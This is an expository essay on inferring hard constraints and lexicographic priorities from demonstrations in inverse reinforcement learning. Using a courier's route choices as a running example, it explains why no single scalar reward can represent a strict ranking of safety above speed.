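# Inferring hard constraints and lexicographic priorities from demonstrations

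## Rewards, forbidden regions and strict priorities

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers what someone wants from a record of what they do. An engineer who wants a robot to drive like a careful person may find that goal hard to write down, but can easily record the person driving. IRL looks for a reward function, a rule that scores every step with a number, under which the recorded behaviour is the best or nearly the best. Most methods assume that such a rule exists and that its scores can be added across steps.

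Two common kinds of preference fit that assumption badly. One is a hard constraint, such as when a driver treats some places or actions as out of bounds whatever the gain. The other is a lexicographic priority, such as when a driver compares routes on safety first and considers speed only when two routes are equally safe. The name comes from dictionaries, which sort words by their first letter and use the second only to break ties. Researchers have developed methods for inferring both from behaviour, but a ban, a large penalty and a strict ranking can be hard to tell apart because they can all lead to the same drive.

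### Decisions, rewards and demonstrations

The usual setting is the Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP lists the states the world can be in, the actions open to an agent in each state, and the probability of each next state given the present state and the chosen action. It also has a distribution over starting states and a reward, one real number per step. "Markov" means that the past matters only through the present state. A policy assigns a probability to each action in each state, and an agent that follows one leaves behind a trajectory, the sequence of states it passed through and actions it took. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, write the probability of a trajectory $\tau$ under a policy $\pi$ as a product:

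$$p_\pi(\tau) = p(s_0)\prod_t \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\; p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

The agent controls the factors $\pi(a_t \mid s_t)$, and the environment determines the rest. The return of a trajectory is the discounted sum of its rewards, $R(\tau)=\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)$, where a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 shrinks later rewards. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a known reward and searches for the policy with the highest expected return. IRL instead infers the reward from demonstrations, which are recorded trajectories of someone doing the task.

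As a running example, a courier drives from a depot to a customer and can choose among three routes. The short route takes four minutes and runs through a school zone. The other two avoid the zone, with the middle route taking six minutes and the long one ten. With a reward of −1 per minute and no discounting, the returns are −4, −6 and −10. Observers have only seen the courier take the middle route.

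Estimating a separate reward for every state would need far more data than anyone has, so IRL methods usually describe each step by a few features and let the reward be a weighted sum of them. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, did this with GPS traces from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles. Their MDP had over 300,000 states, one for each road segment. They summarised a route by 22 counts, such as the miles of each type of road and the number of left turns, and its reward was the weighted sum of these counts, $\theta^\top f$. The fitted weights measured how much each feature changed a route's reward, which the researchers could convert into seconds of driving. On trips not used for fitting, the model's most probable route shared on average 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with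 72.4% for a model that always predicted the fastest route.

Measuring penalties in seconds is useful for predicting what taxi drivers do, but it limits what the weights can express. If a hard left turn carries a penalty of a certain number of seconds, the driver will make the turn whenever it saves more time than that. No finite penalty can therefore rule out the turn if the road network makes the saving large enough.

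### How surprising is a detour?

People do not always take the best route, so a model that allowed only optimal behaviour could not account for a demonstration containing even one mistake. IRL is also inherently ambiguous. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) gives the simplest example, a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal and is therefore consistent with any demonstration.

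Ziebart and colleagues answered both problems with the principle of maximum entropy. Many probability distributions over trajectories reproduce the demonstrator's average feature counts. They chose the one with the greatest entropy, which is the one that builds in no preference beyond what the counts require. It has a simple form. In the notation of Scobee and Sastry, the probability of a trajectory $\xi$ is

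$$P(\xi) = \frac{1}{Z}\, e^{\beta R(\xi)}$$

for every trajectory that the environment allows, and zero for the rest. The constant $Z$, the partition function, is the sum of $e^{\beta R}$ over all allowed trajectories and makes the probabilities add up to 1. Two trajectories with equal reward are equally likely. Otherwise the odds between them depend only on the difference in their rewards, and grow exponentially with it.

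The number $\beta$ describes how closely the demonstrator sticks to the task of maximising reward. At $\beta=0$ the choice is random, and as $\beta$ grows without limit the demonstrator becomes a perfect optimiser. For the courier, if travel time were all that mattered, the model gives these probabilities:

| β | Short route (−4) | Middle route (−6) | Long route (−10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
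| 0.5 | 70.5% | 25.9% | 3.5% |
| 1 | 87.9% | 11.9% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 98.2% | 1.8% | under 0.001% |

At $\beta=1$, a single trip along the middle route is mildly surprising, and ten in a row would have a probability below one in a billion. Carelessness doesn't explain the trips either, because no value of $\beta$ raises the probability of the middle route above 35%. A more careless courier would sometimes take the long route and would still often take the short one. Something other than travel time must be keeping the courier off the short route.

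Only the product $\beta R$ enters the formula, so doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling $\beta$, and Scobee and Sastry fold $\beta$ into the reward. The formula is exact only when actions have deterministic outcomes. When outcomes are random, Ziebart and colleagues offer an approximation that holds if the randomness has little effect on how people behave.

The model also scores whole trajectories rather than building them up turn by turn, which affects the probabilities even of equally good routes. If there are three such routes and two share their first stretch of road, the maximum-entropy model gives each route a probability of one third. A model in which the driver chooses afresh at each junction gives 50% to the separate route and 25% to each of the other two, because they split the probability of taking their shared road.

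### Ban, budget and priority

The courier's reward may be missing a constraint, but writers on safe driving and safe robots tend to use that word for several different things. The differences determine what an agent does when every option violates some constraint.

Scobee and Sastry define a hard constraint as a set of state-action pairs that must never occur. It may cover a state, an action, or every state-action pair with a given feature. They give the example of a generic car model with speeds up to 500 km/h and accelerations up to 12 m/s². For one particular car on one particular road, a speed limit rules out states above 100 km/h and a weak engine rules out accelerations above 4 m/s². The model treats the legal limit and the physical limit in the same way, and an observer at the roadside sees only that the car never goes faster. Scobee and Sastry impose a constraint by deleting the forbidden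 actions from the MDP. Where outcomes are certain, they also delete any action that leads to a state with no permitted actions, and repeat this until no such actions remain. The deletion doesn't depend on reward, so a forbidden action stays unavailable however much time it would save.

An expected-cost budget is looser. A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost function to the MDP, and the agent maximises expected return while keeping the expected total cost at or below a budget $\alpha$. Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2021), in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, note that with any $\alpha$ above zero the agent may enter costly states, as long as the average stays within the limit. If the courier's employer counts each trip through the school zone as a cost of 1 and sets a budget of 0.1 per trip, the best policy is to take the short route on one trip in ten, at random, for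 an average return of −5.8. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, list this need to randomise among the ways constrained MDPs differ from ordinary ones. Randomising also makes a budget hard to spot, because the courier has a 35% chance of making ten trips without entering the zone. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a stricter version, in which the discounted total cost must stay under the threshold with probability 1, not just on average. Setting that threshold to zero amounts to banning costly states.

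A lexicographic priority ranks several reward functions by importance and sets no limit on any of them. In *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022) call a policy lexicographically optimal if it maximises the expected return on the first reward, maximises the second among all policies that do so, and so on down the list. In practice, they treat two options as tied if they differ by less than a small tolerance. In general, no single-number reward can reproduce such an order.

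Shakerinava and colleagues draw a small grid in which leaving certain squares carries a 0.1 probability of disaster. The agent uses reward only to choose between equally safe directions. From one starting square, it goes left because that is safer, giving up a high reward on the right. From another, both directions are equally safe, so it goes right and collects the reward.

The three rules differ most clearly when every option carries some risk. Suppose the courier has a second delivery on an icy day and can take one of two roads. The slow road has a 1% chance of a collision and a return of −10, and the fast road has a 2% chance and a return of −6.

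A ban on any chance of collision rules out both roads, leaving the courier no permitted choice, and it does not distinguish between them even though one is twice as dangerous as the other. Under a priority for safety, the courier takes the slow road, and would still take it if it were an hour slower. A budget of 2% allows both roads, so the courier takes the fast one. A budget of 1.5% makes it optimal to toss a fair coin between the roads, and a budget of 0.5% cannot be met. The budget leads to the same choice as the priority only at exactly 1%, and to set it there someone would have to know beforehand that 1% is the lowest risk this pair of roads can offer. Skalse and colleagues give this as a main reason for using priorities, since a designer may want an agent to be as safe as possible without knowing how safe that is.

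The problem of a ban that no policy can satisfy also arises in implementations. Anwar and colleagues set out to learn hard constraints, but their neural network assigns every state-action pair a feasibility strictly between 0 and 1, so every pair has some constraint cost. No policy would satisfy a budget of exactly zero, so they use a very small positive budget instead.

Strict priorities also have a drawback, because they accept any loss on the lower criterion for the sake of the higher one. Skalse and colleagues tested their algorithms on a grid with unsafe squares, where the agent moves in a random direction on a tenth of its steps. One of their lexicographic algorithms was the safest of all those compared but earned no reward. Two of their other algorithms were somewhat less safe and earned the most reward. A strict order that puts safety first still ranks the agent with no reward highest.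 Shakerinava and colleagues concede that such objectives suit only settings where the criteria cannot be traded off, and that these settings may be less common in practice.

### What the courier's detour leaves open

On the icy roads, the rules give different results because every option carries some risk. On the courier's ordinary map, two of the three routes avoid the school zone. When some option has no violations, a ban and a priority select the same behaviour, as Shakerinava and colleagues illustrate with a path that skirts an unsafe region. A ban rules out the short route, and the middle route is the better of the two that remain. Under a priority for staying out of the zone, the middle and long routes tie on that criterion, and the middle route wins because it is faster.

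Suppose the courier instead uses an ordinary penalty, subtracting a fixed, finite penalty weight from the reward for each trip through the zone. Any weight above 2 lowers the short route's reward below −6 and makes the middle route the best. A courier who always took the best available route would therefore behave identically under all three rules.

The rules lead to different choices once the map changes. If roadworks close the middle route, the courier takes the long one under the ban or the priority. With a penalty weight of 3, however, the short route is worth −7 and the long one −10, so the courier drives past the school. Only a weight above 6 prevents this. If the customer moves to an address that can only be reached by passing a school, the courier stays at the depot under the ban, whereas the priority still selects the road with the least exposure.

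This assumes that the observers know how the courier values time. Otherwise, they could also suppose that the courier dislikes the potholes on the short route or enjoys the view from the middle one. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, note that many combinations of rewards and constraints can explain the same demonstrations. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL), the branch of the field that infers constraints from behaviour, therefore usually takes the simple part of the objective, called the nominal reward, as given. Here, the nominal reward is the negative of the travel time. Anwar and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that most tasks have the form "do this task while not doing these other things", where only the first half is easy to write down.

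With the nominal reward fixed, the observers still have to decide from the middle route whether the courier treats the school zone as closed, assigns a high but finite penalty to entering it, or ranks keeping out of it strictly above speed.

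## Why no single number represents a strict priority

An ordinary reward function can include a finite penalty for entering the school zone, but no reward function can represent a strict ranking of safety above speed. The economist Gerard Debreu proved the basic version of this result in 1954, for someone choosing among fixed options. Reinforcement learning is more complicated because its agents choose among gambles and collect their reward one step at a time.

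### Too many levels of safety

Each option can be described by a pair of real numbers $(x, y)$, where $x$ measures safety and $y$ measures speed. The lexicographic order ranks $(x', y')$ above $(x, y)$ if $x' > x$, or if $x' = x$ and $y' > y$. To represent this order by a single number, we would need a function $u$ that assigns a real number to every pair and always gives the higher-ranked pair the higher number. No such function exists. Debreu proved this in a footnote to the 1954 paper, according to *Chapter 1, Consumer Theory*, a set of worked answers for economics students.

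Suppose $u$ did exist. At any level of safety $x$, a slow option $(x, 0)$ and a faster one $(x, 1)$ are equally safe, so the faster one is better and $u(x,0) < u(x,1)$. Each level of safety therefore gives an interval on the number line, from $u(x,0)$ to $u(x,1)$.

If $x' > x$ is a safer level, even the slow option at $x'$ beats the fast option at $x$, so $u(x,1) < u(x',0)$. The interval for $x$ therefore lies entirely below the interval for $x'$, and no two intervals overlap. Every interval contains a rational number, so we can choose a different rational for each level of safety. But Cantor proved that the rationals can be arranged in a numbered list and the real numbers cannot. There are therefore more levels of safety than rationals, so $u$ cannot exist.

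As Shakerinava and colleagues remark, a square contains exactly as many points as a line, so one can give every pair its own number. But no such numbering also keeps the pairs in order. With only a few options, such as the courier's three routes, anyone can rank them and number them 3, 2 and 1. The problem arises when the first criterion can take a continuous range of values. This happens as soon as the courier may choose at random, since the chance of entering the school zone can then be any number from 0 to 1.

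### The axiom that fails

An agent in a Markov decision process chooses among probability distributions over outcomes, which decision theorists call lotteries. Reward maximisation assumes that the value of a lottery is the average value of its outcomes. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out which preferences allow this. Write $p \succsim q$ when lottery $p$ is at least as good as lottery $q$, and $\alpha p + (1-\alpha) r$ for a lottery that yields $p$ with probability $\alpha$ and $r$ otherwise. Their axioms are:

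- **Completeness:** for any two lotteries, $p \succsim q$ or $q \succsim p$, or both.
- **Transitivity:** if $p \succsim q$ and $q \succsim r$, then $p \succsim r$.
- **Independence:** for any $r$ and any $\alpha$ above 0 and up to 1, $p \succsim q$ exactly when $\alpha p + (1-\alpha) r \succsim \alpha q + (1-\alpha) r$.
- **Continuity:** if $p \succsim q \succsim r$, then for some $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 the mixture $\alpha p + (1-\alpha) r$ is exactly as good as $q$.

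A preference satisfies all four axioms if and only if it ranks lotteries by the expected value of some real-valued utility function. The function is unique except for the choice of zero and unit, like a temperature scale. Independence means that someone who prefers one prize to another also prefers a coin toss for the first to the same coin toss for the second. Continuity means that a good enough prize always makes up for a small enough chance of something bad.

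A strict priority violates continuity. Suppose the courier can have a safe six-minute drive, a safe ten-minute drive, or a six-minute drive that kills a pedestrian, and regards the death as infinitely bad. A gamble between the two six-minute drives is better than the ten-minute drive if the risk of death is zero, and worse if the risk is above zero, however small. Continuity requires some risk at which the courier is indifferent between the gamble and the ten-minute drive, and no such risk exists.

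With any finite penalty weight $w$ on a death, some risk of death is acceptable in exchange for saving four minutes. A six-minute drive with risk $q$ is worth $-6 - qw$ and the safe ten-minute drive is worth −10, so the two are equal at $q = 4/w$, and the faster drive is preferred at any lower risk. The break-even risk is 0.4% for a weight of 1,000 and four in a million for a weight of a million. Raising the weight moves this risk towards zero, but no finite weight makes it zero.

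In 1954, the year of Debreu's proof, the mathematician Melvin Hausner asked what remains if one gives up continuity and keeps the other three axioms. Expected utility survives, but the utility of an outcome becomes a vector, an ordered list of numbers. One averages each entry over the lottery separately and then compares the resulting vectors lexicographically:

$$u >_{\text{lex}} v \iff u_1 = v_1, \ldots, u_{k-1} = v_{k-1} \text{ and } u_k > v_k \text{ for some } k$$

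So any preference that satisfies the first three axioms but has no single-number utility must be lexicographic. Fishburn (1971) later derived the theorem more directly, and McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2017), in *Representation of strongly independent preorders by vector-valued functions*, extended it by showing that a generalised vector representation exists even for someone who declines to compare some lotteries. The vector has finitely many entries when the set of outcomes is finite, but Nakamura, an economist at the University of Tsukuba, points out that Hausner's axioms in general lead to vectors with infinitely many entries.

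Hausner's theorem also limits what anyone could learn about the lower criteria. With two entries, we can multiply each by a positive factor, add a constant to each, and add any multiple of the first entry to the second without changing any choice. The added multiple has no effect because the second entry matters only when two lotteries tie on the first, and then both lotteries gain the same amount. If the courier puts safety strictly first, no choice can show whether the second criterion is speed alone or speed plus a bonus for safety.

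### Safety first

Hausner's theorem leaves open how many entries the vector has and what they measure. Shakerinava and colleagues answer both questions for the case that matters most in safety work. They single out one critically unsafe outcome, $o^\dagger$, and add an axiom that they call Safety First. For all lotteries $p$ and $q$ over safe outcomes, and every $\varepsilon > 0$,

$$\varepsilon\, o^\dagger + (1-\varepsilon)\, p \prec q$$

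However attractive $p$ is and however poor $q$ is, the slightest chance of disaster makes $p$ the worse choice. Among safe lotteries they keep continuity, so that the courier can still trade minutes against fuel in the usual way. These assumptions hold exactly when a two-entry utility of the following form represents the preference, where $u'$ is an ordinary utility for safe outcomes:

$$u(o) = \begin{cases} (0,\; u'(o)) & \text{if } o \text{ is safe} \\ (-1,\; 0) & \text{if } o \text{ is as bad as } o^\dagger \end{cases}$$

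If a lottery is safe with probability $\alpha$ and yields $p$ when it is safe, averaging gives the vector $(\alpha - 1,\; \alpha\, u'(p))$. The second entry is the expected utility of $p$ scaled by $\alpha$. The scaling doesn't affect the ranking, because the second entry matters only between lotteries with the same $\alpha$. In the icy roads example, if the returns of −10 and −6 are the values of a safe trip, the slow road scores $(-0.01, -9.90)$ and the fast road scores $(-0.02, -5.88)$. The slow road ranks higher because its first entry is larger.

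Herzberg's *Elementary non-Archimedean utility theory* (2009) contains an earlier mirror image of this result, in which outcomes are infinitely good instead of infinitely bad. It allows a hierarchy of such outcomes, each so valuable that any chance of it outweighs everything on the levels below. The historical example is Pascal's wager, in which any chance of salvation outweighs every earthly good. The same paper compresses the vector into a single number by using the hyperreals, a number system that contains infinite quantities. If $I$ is infinite, an outcome on level $k$ can have the value $I^k$. Rizza (2015) likewise constructs utility functions for Debreu's plane in number systems larger than the reals. So the impossibility concerns real numbers. It still applies to scalar rewards, which are real numbers by definition, and replacing $I$ with a very large real number would make the penalty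 finite again.

To get from single gambles to driving, Shakerinava and colleagues assume that preferences are memoryless, meaning that what has already happened doesn't alter the ranking of what might come next. The exception is an event that ends the task, after which nothing matters. If $e$ is a safe event that doesn't end the task and $\tau$ is the sequence that follows it, the utility obeys

$$u(e \cdot \tau) = \big(u_1(\tau),\; (1 + u_1(\tau))\, r(e) + \gamma(e)\, u_2(\tau)\big)$$

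The average of $1 + u_1$ over what may follow is the probability that the rest of the trip stays safe, so a reward earned now is multiplied by that probability. If a courier gains two minutes at the first junction and then faces a 10% chance of a collision, the gain counts as 1.8 minutes.

Planning with such vectors works much as it does with ordinary rewards. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that every finite problem has an optimal policy that is deterministic, depends only on the current state, and is optimal from every starting state. A policy is optimal if, in each state, it picks an action whose optimal vector is lexicographically greatest. Their proof assumes a discount factor below 1 for every entry of the vector. The plain probability of safety has a factor of exactly 1, so the theorem covers it only if the designer gives later disasters slightly less weight than earlier ones.

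### Why a budget behaves worse

Expected-cost budgets offer no such guarantee because they can violate the independence axiom as well as continuity. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) shows this with a small problem that has two successive left-or-right choices. The courier's routes are another example.

Under the earlier budget of 0.1 school-zone entries per trip, the courier prefers the middle route to the short one, which breaks the budget. Now suppose this choice applies to only one trip in ten, and the courier takes the middle route on the other nine. Choosing the middle route again means taking it on every trip. Choosing the short route instead stays just within the budget and is faster on average, so the courier now prefers it. The preference has reversed, although both options were mixed with the same route in the same proportion.

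Continuity fails too. The mixture that uses up the whole budget is better than the middle route, which is better than the forbidden short route. Continuity requires some blend of that mixture and the short route to be exactly as good as the middle route. No blend is, because adding any amount of the short route puts the mixture over budget, which makes it worse than the middle route.

An agent whose preferences satisfy independence can choose at a junction by comparing only what lies ahead. Under a budget, however, whether the courier may enter the zone on this trip depends on how rarely it would enter on other trips, including trips that never take place. The best policy may therefore have to choose at random, and it may change with the distribution of starting points. Shakerinava and colleagues attribute the better behaviour of strict priorities to their violating only continuity, not independence.

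### Which rankings of policies a reward can express

These results concern preferences over all conceivable lotteries. An engineer usually has one environment and several measures of performance in it. Can a single reward combine them? Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, start with reward functions $R_1, \ldots, R_k$ and a rule that uses their expected returns $J_1, \ldots, J_k$ to rank every policy. They ask when a single scalar reward would produce the same policy ordering in the same environment. The reward must be Markov, which means that it depends only on the present state and action. Their theorem is that if any such reward works, then a weighted sum works:

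$$R(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i\, R_i(s,a)$$

The proof represents each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. The expected return of any Markov reward is a linear function of these coordinates. If two policies have the same $J_1, \ldots, J_k$, the rule ranks them equally, so a reward that reproduces the rule must give them equal returns. Skalse and Abate show that the available policies fill enough of the space to extend this requirement to all points around them. The return is therefore a linear function that stays constant whenever $J_1, \ldots, J_k$ do, so it must be a combination of them.

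For the courier, this leaves only travel time plus a penalty weight $w$ per entry into the zone, and no value of $w$ reproduces the strict priority's ranking. Suppose one driver always takes the long route, with no entries and a return of −10, while another takes the middle route but turns into the school zone with some small probability $q$. A strict priority for staying out ranks the long-route driver higher for every $q$ above zero. Under the penalty, the second driver's score is $-6 - (w-2)q$, which falls below −10 only if $(w-2)q$ exceeds 4. With a weight of 1,002, the penalty wrongly ranks the second driver higher whenever that driver enters the zone on fewer than 0.4% of trips. A larger weight lowers this threshold but cannot bring it to zero. Always taking the middle route is best under both objectives, which differ only in how they rank drivers who do something worse.

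Skalse and Abate prove that this holds for lexicographic objectives in general, except when one reward in the list alone determines how policies are ranked. A reward is trivial if all policies earn the same return under it. Two rewards are equivalent if they rank policies identically, and opposite if one reverses the other's ranking. No scalar Markov reward can express the priority if the list contains two non-trivial rewards that are neither equivalent nor opposite. If danger were always proportional to time on the road, for instance, safety and speed would be equivalent, and minimising travel time would express both.

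They reach the same result for constraint satisfaction, where the agent maximises $J_2$ provided that $J_1$ reaches a threshold $c$, and policies that fall short are ranked by $J_1$. The exceptions are again degenerate cases, in which the two rewards are equivalent, every policy meets the threshold (so only $J_2$ matters), or no policy meets it (so only $J_1$ matters).

Skalse and Abate extend the last exception to the case where the best attainable $J_1$ equals $c$, which goes slightly too far. At equality, some policies meet the threshold, and $J_2$ still has to rank them. This matters for hard constraints, because when $J_1$ is minus the expected number of zone entries and $c$ is zero, the best attainable $J_1$ equals $c$. The comparison of the two drivers still applies, so no scalar reward reproduces the full ranking for a hard constraint either.

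Most methods for learning rewards from people fit a scalar Markov reward to the data. Skalse and Abate conclude that such methods will often rely on a false model of the person.

### Tasks that need a memory

Scalar rewards fail to capture some tasks for a different reason. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) considers three ways to specify a task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of trajectories. For each, it identifies tasks that no Markov reward captures. One example is the task of always moving in the same direction on a grid, whichever direction that is.

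The smallest interesting example has two states with two actions in each, and the agent must choose a different action in each state. The acceptable policies are therefore action 1 then action 2, or action 2 then action 1. If both policies are optimal, both actions must be optimal in both states. A policy that takes action 1 in both states is then also optimal, even though the task forbids it.

Abel and colleagues found an efficient linear-programming algorithm that either constructs a suitable reward for a given task and finite environment or reports that none exists. They ran it on 200 random sets of acceptable policies per setting, in small environments that typically had four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward. The share of sets with a suitable reward fell as the acceptable policies became less alike.

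Abel and colleagues also proved that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments without any single reward suiting all of them. The courier example shows a milder version of this problem. The penalty weight of 3 stopped working once roadworks closed the middle route, but a heavier weight would have suited both maps.

Bowling and colleagues fitted these results into one framework. Their subject was the reward hypothesis, which the computer scientist Richard Sutton put forward: that everything we mean by goals can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a scalar reward. The four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms already give every history $h$, a sequence of observations and actions, a utility $u(h)$. One can then define the reward of a new step $t$ as the change it makes, $u(h \cdot t) - u(h)$. In general this reward depends on everything that came before. To obtain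 one that depends only on the latest step, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. For any two lotteries over histories $A$ and $B$, and any first step $t$,

$$\tfrac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}(t \cdot A) + \tfrac{\gamma(t)}{1+\gamma(t)} B \;\sim\; \tfrac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}(t \cdot B) + \tfrac{\gamma(t)}{1+\gamma(t)} A$$

where $\sim$ marks indifference. Putting the same step in front of both lotteries must shrink the difference in value between them by the factor $\gamma(t)$, whatever the lotteries contain. If $\gamma(t)$ is 1, the agent doesn't mind which of two equally likely histories the extra step delays. Bowling and colleagues proved that the reward hypothesis holds for Markov rewards exactly when a preference satisfies all five axioms, and they formalised the theorem in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks proofs.

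The two-state task violates the fifth axiom because whether action 2 is good in the second state depends on what the agent did in the first. If the state includes a record of the earlier action, an ordinary reward can express the task. Adding memory doesn't help with a strict priority, because a strict priority violates continuity, one of the first four axioms. Even a reward that depends on the whole history of the drive will trade the school zone off against other goals.

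### Does the ranking of bad policies matter?

If the reward only has to make the right policy optimal, and doesn't have to rank all the courier's bad routes correctly, most of the difficulty disappears. Skalse and Abate also show that any deterministic policy that depends only on the current state can be made uniquely optimal by giving a reward of 0 for the action it prescribes in each state and −1 for every other action. Lexicographic problems have optimal policies of this kind, at least with discounting, so in a known, finite environment some scalar reward always selects one. Often a sufficiently large penalty also works.

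The 0-and-−1 reward is useless as a specification, since one has to know the answer before writing it down. Skalse and Abate reply more broadly that a reward has to rank imperfect policies correctly, because in complex environments such as robotics those are usually the only policies that learning algorithms find. Abel and colleagues illustrate this with a grid that has a goal square and a fire. Telling the agent only to reach the goal as fast as possible doesn't distinguish an agent that walks into the fire from one that never leaves the starting square.

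Demonstrations give another reason to care about the rewards of suboptimal routes, because people make mistakes. The maximum-entropy model predicts how often a driver makes each mistake from the reward of the mistaken route. Suppose the courier's middle route earned 0 and the other two −1. The middle route would correctly be optimal, but the model would predict that a careful courier strays into the school zone as often as onto the long route. If the courier's only mistakes were long detours, that would be evidence of the constraint, but observers could not use it with this reward.

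Still, most applications don't need a complete ranking. An application may never require a choice between the driver who enters the zone on one trip in ten thousand and the one who always takes ten minutes, and in that case a penalty that misranks them does no harm. Engineers would like to know how much they can lose by approximating a strict priority with a weighted sum, which Skalse and Abate list as a question for future work. Shakerinava and colleagues also accept that a simpler scalar reward may be enough when the environment is known and fixed.

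### The drive for a cup of coffee

Common sense supports continuity. Almost every car journey carries some chance of killing someone, yet people drive across town for a cup of coffee. If they regarded a death as infinitely worse than going without coffee, they would stay at home. They behave as if a death carries a large but finite penalty, and they accept the risk because it is small.

Bowling and colleagues, responding to a more general worry about human irrationality, distinguish people's goals from how they behave in pursuing them. Drivers may put life first but fail to act accordingly. A designer deciding what a robot ought to do can use this defence, but it helps less in inverse reinforcement learning, which has to infer the drivers' goals from their driving.

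*VNM expected utility theory*, an online essay, proposes another way to reconcile the two, by reading a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility as covering only the preferences comparable with the strongest ones at stake. Being indifferent between two options would then mean not caring enough about the difference to give up any chance of the important things, and weaker preferences could break the tie. This makes an ordinary utility function the top layer of a lexicographic one. But it doesn't fit the coffee drinker, who accepts a slightly lower chance of something important in exchange for something trivial.

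The objection is strongest when the top criterion is a probability of harm that no option reduces to zero. Two roads will almost never have exactly the same collision risk, so a courier who puts safety strictly before speed would drive an extra hour to lower that risk by one in a billion. Speed would hardly ever affect the choice, and the priority would be close to simply minimising collisions, which a scalar reward can express. Treating risk differences below some threshold as ties would let speed affect the choice more often.

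A strict priority makes more sense for what the agent fully controls. The courier can be certain of avoiding the school zone on either of two routes, so exact ties are common and speed can affect the choice. Many rules that people call absolute also concern what the driver does, such as entering a street or passing a red light, and leave the remaining small risks of driving to ordinary trade-offs.

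A refusal to take a risk, like the courier's detour, is consistent with both a strict priority and a finite penalty weight. A courier who turns down a one-in-a-million risk of a death to save four minutes may have a strict priority or any weight above four million minutes per death. We could prove that the weight is finite only if the courier accepted an offer with a smaller risk or a larger saving.

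## When a large enough penalty does the same job

An engineer with only one map needs the right driving on that map and doesn't need to rank every bad driver correctly. If some finite penalty weight produces the right driving, the engineer can use any standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. Such a weight exists more often than the impossibility results suggest, and the engineer can often work out how large it has to be.

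### What a reward can make optimal

In an appendix, Skalse and Abate extend the reward of 0 and −1, which makes a single policy optimal, to sets of policies. If each state has a list of acceptable actions, a reward of 0 for listed actions and −1 for all others makes the optimal policies exactly those that choose only listed actions. Conversely, the optimal policies for any reward are exactly those that keep to some set of lists. An action's value in a given state is the same under every optimal policy, so the best actions in each state form its list.

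Both of the courier's possible rules have this form. Once a ban has removed the forbidden actions, finding the fastest permitted route is an ordinary problem, and its best actions form a list. For strict priorities, the theorem of Shakerinava and colleagues shows that the list consists of the lexicographically best actions in each state. So in a finite problem with discounting, some ordinary reward has the same optimal policies as the strict priority.

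Rules that require randomness do not have this form. No reward makes "play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability" the only optimal policy, because if all three moves are optimal, always playing rock is optimal too. The same is true of a rule that a courier must enter the school zone on exactly one trip in ten.

Choosing a penalty weight takes less knowledge than listing the right actions for every state.

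### Four, two, one

Suppose a dispatcher judges each trip by three yes-or-no criteria, in strict order of importance: the courier stayed out of the school zone, ran no red light, and arrived on time. If meeting them earns 4, 2 and 1 points respectively, the eight possible results score from 7 down to 0, in the same order as under strict priority. A trip that meets only the first criterion scores 4, and one that meets only the other two scores 3. The score is the three answers read as a binary number. If each criterion had ten grades from 0 to 9, weights of 100, 10 and 1 would work for the same reason.

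In general, the smallest step on one criterion has to outweigh the largest possible swing on all the criteria below it. The designer therefore needs to know how far the lower criteria can vary. Skalse and Abate similarly remark that approximating a lexicographic objective with weights takes some prior knowledge of the highest return each reward allows.

*Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) uses a bounded bonus of this kind to train AI agents that search for information before they answer a question. The main reward is the answer's F1 score, a measure of correctness between 0 and 1. The bonus is 0.25 times the agent's progress in retrieving information, which is also scored between 0 and 1. A fully correct answer therefore always ranks above one with an F1 of zero, and the bonus still separates attempts whose answers are equally good. But the bonus can reverse the order of partly correct answers.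 An answer with an F1 of 0.6 and no retrieval progress gets a total of 0.60, while one with an F1 of 0.5 and full progress gets 0.75. To choose the weight, the researchers tried several values on 3,840 saved attempts and measured how often the bonus reversed the order of 2,617 pairs with unequal F1 scores.

The dispatcher's weights also fail when outcomes are uncertain. A plan that satisfies every criterion except for a 10% chance of entering the school zone has an expected score of 6.6. A plan that certainly stays out of the zone, but runs a red light and arrives late, scores only 4, although the strict priority prefers it. The top weight would have to exceed 30 to reverse this ranking, or 300 if the chance were 1%. If probabilities can take any value, two plans' chances of entering the zone can differ by an arbitrarily small amount, so no finite weight is large enough for every case.

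### Why a finite problem has a finite weight

A finite weight can nevertheless pick the right policy, even when the courier may choose at random. The reason is geometric. For a given policy, let $\rho(s,a)$ be the share of time, with later steps discounted, that the agent spends taking action $a$ in state $s$, and let $\rho(s)$ be the total for that state over all actions. Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, explains that these shares obey one balance equation for each state:

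$$\rho(s) = (1-\gamma)\,p_0(s) + \gamma \sum_{u,b} p(s \mid u,b)\,\rho(u,b)$$

The right side adds up the ways of reaching $s$, either by starting there, with probability $p_0(s)$, or by taking some action $b$ in some state $u$ and arriving in $s$. Conversely, any non-negative numbers that satisfy all the equations belong to some policy. With finitely many states and actions, these shares fill a polytope, a shape with flat sides and finitely many corners, and each corner corresponds to a deterministic policy.

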